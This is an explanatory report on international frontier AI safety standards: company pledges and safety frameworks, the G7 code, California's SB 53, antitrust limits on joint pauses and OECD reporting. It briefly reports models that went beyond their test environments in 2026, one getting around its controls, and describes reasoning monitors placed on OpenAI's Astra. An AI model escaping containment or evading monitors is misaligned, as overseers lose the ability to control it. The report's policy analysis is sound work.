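# International standards for frontier AI safety: the documents and their legal force

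## What a safety standard is and what makes it binding

Frontier AI safety standards set out how developers of the most capable AI models should look for severe risks and what they should do when they find them. Companies, governments and standards bodies have written many such documents since 2023. Some are a company's promises about its own conduct, and others are statutes with penalties.

People call nearly all of these texts "standards", but the word has a narrower meaning in industry. *AI governance and standards* (2025), from the International Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, defines a standard as a document that specifies requirements, guidelines or characteristics for a product, service, process or system. Voluntary bodies with fixed rules of procedure write these documents by consensus. A standard is binding only when a law or contract requires it. On 18 November 2026,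 Governor Gavin Newsom's office evidently used the word more loosely when it announced next steps on "mandatory safety standards" in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

### Frontier models and training compute

A general-purpose AI model can do many kinds of task, such as writing text, programming or operating a computer, while older AI systems did one job each. Developers train the model on large amounts of data, and companies then build it into products. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. It also points out that a fault in one model can spread to every application that depends on it. Both facts help explain why the documents mostly address the few companies that make the models rather than the many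 that use them.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Governments at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 used the term for general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced AI models", according to the law firm Freshfields in *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*. This definition is meant to shift as models improve. The World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, also defines the frontier by capability in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), and sets no fixed threshold for model size or computing power.

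A definition like that is harder to use in a law than in a pledge, because a company needs to know whether the law applies to it, preferably before it pays to train a model. Lawmakers have therefore turned to training compute, the total amount of arithmetic used to train a model. It is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Each is a single calculation, such as one multiplication, on numbers with a decimal point. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need about 3,200 years to reach that threshold, while ten thousand such chips working together would need about four months.

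A developer can estimate this number in advance, which is a great advantage. But compute is only a proxy for what a model can do, and it may be becoming a worse one. Bengio and colleagues note that developers increasingly improve their models by having them use more compute when answering a question, which does not count as training compute. California's legislature seems to have expected a problem like this, because it required the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether the definition needs to change.

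### The harms the documents address

Most of the documents concentrate on three dangers. A model could give someone the expertise to make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It could carry out a cyberattack or help a person do so. Or its developer could lose control of it, which Bengio and colleagues describe as AI systems operating outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it.

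The evidence for the three is uneven. In 2025, several developers released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out, after testing, that the models would help novices develop weapons. Bengio and colleagues add that nobody knows how far practical obstacles, such as obtaining materials, still hold novices back. The evidence on cyberattacks is stronger. Criminals and groups with links to states already use general-purpose AI in their operations, and in one competition an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software.

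Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026 that current systems lacked the capabilities needed for loss of control, but that judgement soon looked dated. The World Internet Conference cites incidents from the summer of 2026 in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic went beyond the intended limits of test environments and affected real systems. OpenAI's model got around the controls, while Anthropic had set up the test environments wrongly. Neither case meets the full definition of loss of control, which requires that people have no clear way to regain control, but both show models acting on outside systems that their developers never meant them to touch.

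California's law also limits "catastrophic risk" to a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of one of a few listed types. The European Union instead uses the term "systemic risk" for large-scale risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models. (Bengio and colleagues use the same term differently, for the effects of widespread AI use on work and society.) Fraud and false information, which the World Internet Conference counts among the most pressing harms today, are mostly peripheral to these documents or outside their scope.

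### Six kinds of text

Six kinds of document matter here, and they differ in who writes them and whom they bind.

- A pledge is a public promise by companies about their own conduct. Sixteen developers made one at Seoul, and the text is in UK Government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).
- An intergovernmental code is guidance that governments agree on and address to companies or other organisations. The G7 group of large economies issued one in October 2023, which European Commission's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Advanced AI Systems* (2023) presents as "voluntary guidance".
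- A technical standard is a document that a recognised standards body adopts by consensus. ISO/IEC 42001, on how an organisation should manage its AI work, comes from two international bodies, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC).
- A code of practice turns a general legal duty into practical steps that a company may take to meet it. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice does this for part of the EU AI Act.
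- A statute is a law that a legislature passes. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and the law firm Goodwin calls it the first frontier AI safety legislation in the United States in *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).
- A treaty is an agreement that binds the states that join it, and it usually reaches a company only through those states' own laws. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization.

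Lawyers use the term soft law for texts that state expectations but create no legal duty by themselves. These include pledges, intergovernmental codes, technical standards and declarations in which governments state common aims. Such declarations are easy to mistake for company pledges, and the Seoul summit produced one of each on the same day. In the declaration, reproduced in the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), ten countries and the EU affirmed their dedication to international cooperation on AI. Companies made promises about their own models in a separate pledge.

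Bengio and colleagues concluded in February 2026 that AI risk management remained largely voluntary, though a small number of jurisdictions were beginning to turn some practices into legal requirements. They thought it too early to assess in detail how those requirements would affect companies' practices or actual risks. John Bailey records in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) that by October 2026 New York and Illinois had joined California in enacting frontier AI laws.

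| Date | Document | Issuer or signatories | Kind of text | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 23894 | ISO and IEC | Technical standards | ICC |
| July 2023 | Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services | Cyberspace Administration of China and other agencies | Administrative rules | World Internet Conference |
| 30 October 2023 | Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct | G7 | Intergovernmental code | European Commission |
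| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU | Intergovernmental declaration | World Internet Conference |
| 21 May 2024 | Frontier AI Safety Commitments | 16 developers; others joined later | Company pledge | UK Government |
| 21 May 2024 | Seoul Declaration | Ten countries and the EU | Intergovernmental declaration | Australian Government |
| 2024; duties for general-purpose models from 2 August 2025 | EU AI Act | European Union | Statute | World Internet Conference |
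| December 2024 | Chinese AI safety commitments | 17 companies, through the AI Industry Alliance of China | Company pledge | Bengio and colleagues |
| 2025 | Hiroshima Process Reporting Framework | G7 | Voluntary reporting scheme | ICC |
| July 2025 | General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | European Commission | Code of practice | Bengio and colleagues |
| 2025 | AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | Chinese authorities | Government guidance | Bengio and colleagues |
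| 29 September 2025; in effect 1 January 2026 | SB 53 | California | Statute | Goodwin |
| In force 22 January 2026 | AI Basic Act | South Korea | Statute | World Internet Conference |
| 31 March 2026 | AI Guidelines for Business, version 1.2 | Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry | Government guidance | World Internet Conference |
| July 2026 | Agreement on the Establishment of the World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 countries | Treaty | World Internet Conference |
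| By October 2026 | Frontier AI laws of New York and Illinois | The two states | Statutes | American Enterprise Institute |

### Four questions instead of one

This list can be sorted into binding and non-binding texts, as the research programme K4DD does in *Shaping the Future of AI* (2025). The paper explains that governments like non-binding texts because they can adopt them faster and change them more easily, and because more parties will join when there is no built-in penalty for non-compliance.

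This division between voluntary and binding documents works well enough for statements of principle, but less well for rules about frontier models. For example, SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, but lets the developer choose the level of ability at which it will treat a model as dangerous and the safeguards it will then apply. The framework is partly voluntary and partly binding, because the developer decides most of its content but must then follow it. Violations of the law carry civil penalties.

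It is more useful to ask four separate questions of any text: who it covers, whether a developer may decline it, what happens after a breach, and who checks compliance. Texts can differ on any one of these without differing on the others.

Even strict rules can have narrow coverage. A pledge covers only those who sign it. The framework duty in California's SB 53 applies only to developers that pass the compute test and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A small company is therefore exempt, however capable its model. The G7 code has no such limits, and companies, universities, charities and public bodies may all endorse it. It reaches far more organisations than SB 53 does, but it is voluntary, while SB 53 is legally binding.

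Developers are sometimes only partly free to decline a standard. A company can refuse to sign the EU's Code of Practice, which is one way of showing compliance with the AI Act, but it still has to meet the Act's requirements. ISO/IEC 42001 is voluntary, but a customer can require it in a purchasing contract, and a supplier that wants the sale then has little choice. Legislators can also give a standard some legal weight. Under EU law, authorities presume that a company that follows a harmonised standard (a European standard that the European Commission requested and officially cited) has met the legal requirement the standard covers. According to ICC, ISO standards do not get this treatment unless the European standards bodies adopt them.

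The consequences of a breach range from bad publicity, to a failed audit or lost contract, to a fine. The word "built-in" matters in K4DD's remark about cost because, although a pledge contains no penalty of its own, another law may impose one, such as a law against misleading the public.

Checking compliance is the least developed part of these arrangements. Independent auditors can examine a company against ISO/IEC 42001. For the safety frameworks that developers write themselves, Bengio and colleagues found no standardised external audits and little public information that outsiders could use to judge compliance. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes California's approach this way: companies design their own practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies gain the power to verify the companies' claims. It adds that the state still needs to strengthen its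 capacity for evaluation and assessment.

Other governments are in a similar position. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries from public information and found that about two-thirds had relatively stable arrangements for setting and updating standards, but fewer than 30% had them for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The measure is rough and the sample doesn't represent the world, but it suggests that governments have made more progress in writing rules than in tracking their results.

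Britain has capable testers but no frontier AI statute for them to enforce. Its AI Security Institute tests frontier models with their developers' cooperation. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee praised this work in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), but warned that the institute is not a regulator and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee it access to a new model before release. If its testers think a model is unsafe and the company disagrees, the institute has no power to stop the release.

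## Company pledges and the safety frameworks they produced

In July 2023, seven American AI companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised to test their models with outside help before release, report what the models could and could not do, and protect unreleased model weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns during training, and anyone who steals them can run the model without its maker's safeguards. The commitments did not require the companies to say how dangerous a model would have to be for them to withhold it.

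Ten months later, at the Seoul summit, companies repeated nearly all of these promises in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments and added the one that had been missing.

### What the companies promised in Seoul

Nine of the first sixteen signatories were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere of Canada, Mistral AI of France, Naver and Samsung Electronics of South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu of China. In February 2025 the UK Government added more names, bringing the total to twenty.

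The main promise was to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" by the next summit, in France. According to the UK Government's text, each company would set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable unless reduced, explain how it chose them, and give examples of models that would cross them. It would assess risks before releasing a model and, where appropriate, before and during training. If it could not keep the risks below its thresholds, it promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

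That last promise is strong, but each company decides when it applies. A signatory sets its own thresholds, consults its home government about them only "as appropriate", and judges for itself whether a model has crossed one. Signatories can also change their approach, as long as they explain the change publicly. They agreed on no penalty for breaking a promise and appointed nobody to investigate.

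*Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an undated list by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, includes twelve companies with a published framework and six signatories without one: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Some of the companies without a framework may have published one since.

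### How a safety framework works

Most frameworks consist of if-then commitments, in which the company promises to apply a certain safeguard if a model turns out to have a certain dangerous ability. Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within about eight months.

The company starts with a threat model, a specific account of how someone could use the AI to cause a disaster, or how the AI could cause one itself. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes two threat models for chemical and biological weapons. In one, people with roughly an undergraduate science degree use a model to make a weapon of a known kind. In the other, a well-funded team uses a model to design a new weapon, which would otherwise require the help of one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists.

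For each threat, the company then sets a capability threshold, the level of ability at which the threat would become realistic. The two weapons threats need separate thresholds because a model could help an amateur follow a known method long before it could replace a leading specialist.

Staff or outside testers then evaluate the model by giving it tasks that resemble parts of the threat. They have to try hard to get the model's best performance, since a determined criminal would do the same. In a log of changes to its policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that some of its early evaluations left out basic techniques for this, such as letting the model try a task several times and keeping the best answer. The company thought it unlikely that this had led it to underestimate its models by much.

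If a model reaches the threshold, the company has to apply the matching safeguards. METR (2025) divides these into security for the model's weights and restrictions on what users can do with the model. A common restriction is a classifier, a separate program that blocks dangerous requests and answers.

At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated officer decide whether the safeguards are good enough to go ahead, then inform the board. The decision needs the board's approval only when the argument for going ahead rests largely on the claim that other companies' models already pose similar risks.

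The evaluations are probably the weakest part of this process, because a threshold is only useful if the company can tell when a model has crossed it. In a post, Anthropic (2026) describes a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models pass most of the quick tests, so it can no longer argue that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a trial in a real laboratory to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end.

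### One commitment in practice: OpenAI's Astra

In early August 2026, OpenAI was testing an unreleased model, Astra, under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The framework covers three kinds of dangerous ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development.

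A model reaches the Critical threshold in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and write working attacks on them, all without human help. It also reaches the threshold if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal. OpenAI had rated its earlier models no higher than High.

On 6 August OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, and it announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. It also isolated the test environments, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and set up monitors that read the model's reasoning and can interrupt risky actions. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety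 rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the extra compute for the new monitoring at about 20%.

On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model met the Critical threshold, the first model it had classified at that level. The company did not cancel Astra, but set out the stronger safeguards that the model would need for release.

The commitment seems to have worked much as intended. OpenAI acted on a suspicion before it had proof, and it made real sacrifices. But it also wrote the threshold, ran the tests and decided which work to pause. Phrases such as "many hardened real-world critical systems" leave it a lot of room for judgement. Outsiders learned of the episode because OpenAI chose to announce it. Constantin reported that by 18 August the company was also rewriting the framework.

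### How the frameworks differ

The three best-known frameworks follow the same general pattern but don't cover the same risks. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (updated April 2026) is built around "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm unless the company takes extra measures.

| Developer and version | Main risks covered | Example of a threshold | What happens when a model reaches it |
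|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4, July 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by AI systems; automated research | The model significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use a weapon | Anthropic keeps its current protections or better ones and reports on the risk; the fuller list of measures is a recommendation to the whole industry |
| OpenAI, version 2, April 2025, under revision since August 2026 | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement | The model finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without help | Safeguards before release at High, and during development too at Critical |
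| Google DeepMind, version 3.1, April 2026 | Weapons, cyberattacks and other misuse; AI systems acting against their developers' intentions; automated AI research | A critical capability level in one of these areas | An internal body must approve a written safety case before broad release |

None of the four thresholds in Anthropic's policy covers cyberattacks, the danger that led OpenAI to restrict Astra. A model with the same hacking skills would not cross a threshold because of those skills alone, though Anthropic could still decide to hold it back.

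The companies also disagree about persuasion. OpenAI stopped tracking it in April 2025, saying it did not meet the company's definition of severe harm. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz disagreed in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, pointing out that the old Critical threshold described a model able to persuade almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. Five months later, Google DeepMind (2025) added a critical level for harmful manipulation.

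Thresholds for automated AI research are especially hard to define. Anthropic will treat its threshold as crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the rate of progress doubles and AI is plausibly the cause. In the policy's example, developers use three times as much compute over a year and their methods become three times as efficient, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9 times. Doubling the rate would fit two such years of progress into one, for a gain of about 9 × 9 = 81 times.

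In July 2026 Anthropic added that steady or slowing progress would not meet the threshold, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. It reasoned that the threshold is meant to detect the start of a runaway acceleration, and a steady trend might well stay steady. The drawback is that AI could be doing most of the research without the threshold being crossed, if other sources of progress were declining at the same time.

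METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared twelve companies' frameworks in December 2025 and found conditions for halting development in eight of them. Amazon and xAI (now SpaceXAI) were among the four companies without any. Amazon did describe how often it would run evaluations and how it would try to get a model's best performance, but METR found neither in xAI's framework.

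### When the author rewrites the promise

A company can also change what it has promised. Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy, five of them between February and July 2026. The chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy propose each change, and the board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees choose some of the company's directors. Anthropic must publish every new version and log the changes, but it does not need an outsider's consent.

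In May 2025 Anthropic activated a stricter set of safeguards, ASL-3, for the first time. That same month it made a seemingly small change to the security part of the standard, dropping the requirement to protect model weights against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the main danger at that level was large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, and that this was more likely to result from a trick that defeats the safeguards for everyone than from theft by an employee. The argument is reasonable, but the timing was awkward because the company made it just as it had to meet the standard.

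Anthropic made a much larger change in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes itself as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that keep the risks acceptable. Version 3.0 replaced this commitment with two lists. The first contains what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do. The second contains measures it thinks the whole industry should take, but Anthropic states that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

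Anthropic gave several reasons. If one careful company stopped while the others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world might be less safe. The ambiguous test results made it hard to persuade anyone else to act, and the US government had shifted its focus to competitiveness and growth. A single company might also be unable to put in place some of the safeguards Anthropic expected to need. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which judged that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic said it could have defined the higher safety levels loosely enough to meet them easily, but that this would have defeated their purpose.

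Critics answer that the old promise mattered most when competition made it hard to keep. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, raises the further worry that other developers will now weaken their own frameworks. Companies that copy each other's promises may also copy decisions to weaken them. Anthropic had hoped for a "race to the top", in which companies copied each other's safeguards, and it credits its first policy with prompting OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write theirs.

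An appendix to the current policy keeps part of the old promise. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model, it will delay its own until it has a strong safety argument. It will also delay if all the competitors with such models can show strong safety measures and its own are weaker. But Anthropic has no duty to wait if a competitor is close behind and lacks strong safety measures, which is also when a pause would hurt Anthropic most. In other cases, the company writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing, which states an intention without committing it to pause.

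Two things count in Anthropic's favour. The old promise was less firm than it looked, because earlier versions already warned that the company might relax its safeguards if a competitor went ahead without them. And although the new version gives Anthropic more freedom to accept risks, it also requires the company to tell the public more about them. Anthropic must publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and a roadmap of safety goals against which it publicly grades its own progress. The risk report itself must have an outside review only if the Trust asks for one, or if the report covers models past the automated-research threshold and the public version leaves out important information.

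OpenAI and Google DeepMind also take account of what other developers do. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to AINews' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race*. The critical post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* describes that version as more clearly organised than the previous one, but says it "isn't much of a commitment", partly because OpenAI had not said how sure it must be that its safeguards work. Google DeepMind accepts that its security measures bring their full benefit only if the rest of the industry adopts them, according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms.

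Anthropic and OpenAI now each keep a separate document for their legal duties. OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework in May to cover California's law and the EU's Code of Practice. OpenAI described its older Preparedness Framework as the foundation, with some practices that go beyond the law. A company can therefore loosen its voluntary framework without necessarily changing the one that regulators read.

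### Why competitors cannot simply promise together

American antitrust law makes it risky for companies to promise jointly to be cautious, even though that is the obvious answer if each company's caution depends on its competitors. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits any contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms, an approach known as the rule of reason. But they treat a few kinds of agreement, including agreements among competitors to limit output, as illegal per se, regardless of any justification.

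A joint pause in AI development looks a lot like an illegal agreement between competitors under Section 1 of the US Sherman Act. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) compares possible designs. A company that pauses on its own, even under public pressure, runs little legal risk, because Section 1 applies only to agreements. Separate contracts between each company and a common auditor, who tests the models and triggers the pauses, are easier to defend, but one company's failed test still holds back another company's product. A formal agreement to pause carries the most risk. The features that would make a pause work, such as firm commitments, verification and consequences for cheating, are also the best evidence of an illegal agreement.

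Safety may not be much of a defence either. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineers' association argued that competitive bidding would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this as a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be kinder to AI companies, since the possible harms are catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who never bought the product. Still, a company's lawyers have to consider that litigation could last years and lead to triple damages, and that state attorneys general can sue even if federal officials decide not to.

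The Seoul commitments mostly avoid the problem, because each company sets its own thresholds and no company's promise depends on another's. The commitments in Anthropic's appendix do depend on what competitors do, but Anthropic only has to watch them and doesn't need their agreement. The problem arises when companies want firmer commitments.

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown (Fortune, 2026). On 12 September, Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to slow down together. He wanted the government to mediate the companies' talks or at least "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind responded favourably the same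 day. Altman added that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption to begin (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026).

Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued all four companies in a federal court in California, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of paying users. They argue that the companies agreed to slow down and that this makes the subscriptions less valuable. They object to the "shortcut" of collective restraint, but not to a company slowing down on its own or to companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

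The complaint relies on the companies' public statements, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). This may be its weak point, since executives who praise the same idea on the same day have not necessarily agreed to anything. But the suit also shows the risk that Felstead described, because the companies were taken to court before anyone had signed a pause agreement.

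The request for an antitrust waiver has met with scepticism, although some senators had tried to add an AI exemption to the annual defence bill (Gold 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for more regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). The Trump administration dismissed the bid as "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). That report describes the companies as seeking a broad exemption, whereas Amodei had publicly asked for a narrow one. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request a ruse.

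Others doubt that the companies need an exemption. The lawyer Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves them more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) considered whether safety cooperation among competitors fits within existing law or needs clearer guidance from regulators. Guidance would help most with activities like sharing test results, which are very different from an agreement to stop selling a product. For a real pause, Felstead thinks the cleanest solution is a statute that orders developers to stop at specified thresholds. Companies that obey the same law are not conspiring with each other. In June 2026 he saw no sign that Congress was about to pass such a statute.

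## Agreements between governments: the G7 code, treaties and proposed bodies

Companies risk an antitrust suit if they agree among themselves to slow down AI development, but governments can make such an agreement openly and impose it on every developer within their borders. Governments have signed many texts on advanced AI since 2023. Few oblige them to do anything about a dangerous model, and the most detailed treaty is not yet in force.

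### The G7 code of conduct

The G7 published its Hiroshima code two days before the Bletchley summit, near the end of Japan's year as president of the group. In a statement printed in the Daily Compilation of Presidential Documents (2023), the leaders "welcome" the code and promise to review and update it. The code is a political text in which seven governments and the EU set out how other organisations should behave. The leaders did not sign it as an agreement with one another, and no parliament has to ratify it.

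The code lists eleven actions, which fall into five groups by purpose. The actions are numbered as in the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

| Purpose | Actions |
|---|---|
| Finding and reducing risks | Test systems before and after release, with help from independent outsiders (1); look for flaws, incidents and misuse once a system is in use (2) |
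| Informing others | Publish a report on each significant release, covering abilities, limits and test results (3); share information about incidents and dangerous abilities with other developers, governments and researchers (4) |
| Managing the organisation | Adopt and disclose policies for managing risk (5); protect model weights and other secrets, including from insiders (6) |
| Protecting content and data | Help people recognise AI-generated content, for example with watermarks (7); look after the quality of training data, and protect personal data and intellectual property (11) |
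| Directing research | Give priority to safety research (8); work on problems such as climate change, health and education (9); help develop technical standards (10) |

The first action lists risks that developers should test for. These include weapons and cyberattacks, which companies' own frameworks later concentrated on, and models that copy themselves or train other models, a fairly unusual concern for heads of government in 2023. The list also covers bias, disinformation, threats to privacy, and chain reactions that could affect an entire city. The G7 asks organisations to act in proportion to the risks but does not rank them, so a company that works hard on watermarks and does little about weapons could still say that it follows much of the code.

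Unlike the companies' Seoul commitments, the G7 code has no risk thresholds. Its nearest equivalent is a statement that organisations should not develop or deploy systems in ways that "pose substantial risks to safety, security and human rights". The G7 did not define "substantial" or appoint anyone to decide when a risk is substantial.

The code's wording is soft almost throughout. Organisations "should" do some things and "are encouraged" to do others, often only "as appropriate". In a few places they "commit" to something, although developers do not have to sign the code. The governments themselves promised little beyond keeping the code up to date and developing tools to monitor whether organisations follow it.

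The G7 also presented the code as a stopgap, which organisations are to follow "while governments develop more enduring and/or detailed governance and regulatory approaches". Each jurisdiction may implement the actions in its own way. The G7 did not offer the code as a substitute for law, but a government that never legislates can continue to cite it.

### Reporting to the OECD

The G7 kept its promise about monitoring. In 2024, under Italy's presidency, it asked the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy countries, to find ways to monitor how organisations apply the code (UK government, *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process*, 2024). After a pilot, the OECD opened its reporting framework on 7 February 2025.

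Participating organisations fill in an online questionnaire based on the code's eleven actions. CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation* lists the main topics, including risk identification, information security, organisational governance and content authentication. The OECD publishes the full answers on its website under each organisation's name and invites participants to update them every year.

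Participation is voluntary, and the answers are self-reported. The OECD lists participants on its site but does not certify them, as CADE notes, and taking part does not count as compliance with any other set of rules. Readers can compare how two companies describe their testing, but cannot tell from the reports whether either company did the tests.

Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* (2025) lists thirteen companies that had committed to reporting when the framework opened. Six were American, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The other seven were Japanese, and most of them are better known for other work than for frontier models, as NTT and KDDI are for telecoms. The list did not include Meta, xAI or any Chinese developer.

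The OECD published the first 19 reports in April 2025, and its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* gives a total of 25 for the first round. That is a small number for a scheme backed by the G7 and open to organisations anywhere. It is less of a problem for frontier AI, where only a few companies matter and several of them had promised at the start to report.

On 2 June 2026 the OECD launched version 2.0 and asked organisations that wanted a place in its next review to submit reports by 1 September (OECD (2026)). Organisations that use AI systems can now take part, as well as those that build them, and the OECD has simplified the process with small and medium-sized firms in mind. Its deputy secretary-general, Yasushi Masaki, told IT-Online that a broad range of participants would help industries adopt AI. Wider adoption is a reasonable aim, but it is separate from checking what the largest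 developers do. The revision seems designed to bring in more reports, but additional reports from small firms will not make any report easier to verify.

The scheme may still have some effect inside companies. The *Reporting Framework* from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications says that participants found the exercise useful internally. This is plausible, since a company has to find out what its practices are before it can report them.

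### What governments promised one another at the summits

Unlike the G7 code, which sets out actions for developers, the declarations from the AI summits mostly record governments' views. At Bletchley in November 2023, countries including the United States and China recognised that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm, and they agreed to study the risks together while each made its own policies. In Seoul in May 2024, governments promised closer cooperation, including between their testing institutes. The Paris statement of February 2025 put more emphasis on inclusion and sustainability, and the United States and Britain declined to sign it. The New Delhi declaration of February 2026 shifted the emphasis further towards spreading the benefits of AI. None of the four declarations committed a state to pass a law, test a model before release or stop a dangerous one. Their practical results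 came from work that governments chose to fund afterwards, such as the international scientific report that Bengio chairs.

Both governments and companies signed a newer text, from November 2026. The French presidency (Élysée) published it on 9 November as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). The Government of the Netherlands published it the next day as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) and filed it as a diplomatic statement. The signatories accept that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone.

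Anadolu Agency's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026) lists the declaration's first signatories. They are the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, and the heads of ten companies and four civil-society bodies. The companies include Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, but not Google, Meta, Amazon or SpaceXAI. The United States, China and Britain are also absent, although the declaration remains open to new signatories.

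*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the companies promised mechanisms for shutting their systems down. That is more concrete than most of what governments produced at the earlier summits. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the call lacks enforcement power, and that criticism seems right. Promising to have a shutdown mechanism is also weaker than promising to use it under stated conditions, which the safety frameworks were supposed to do.

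### The Council of Europe convention

Unlike all of these, a treaty binds the states that join it. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature on 5 September 2024. As its official title suggests, the treaty mainly concerns AI's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

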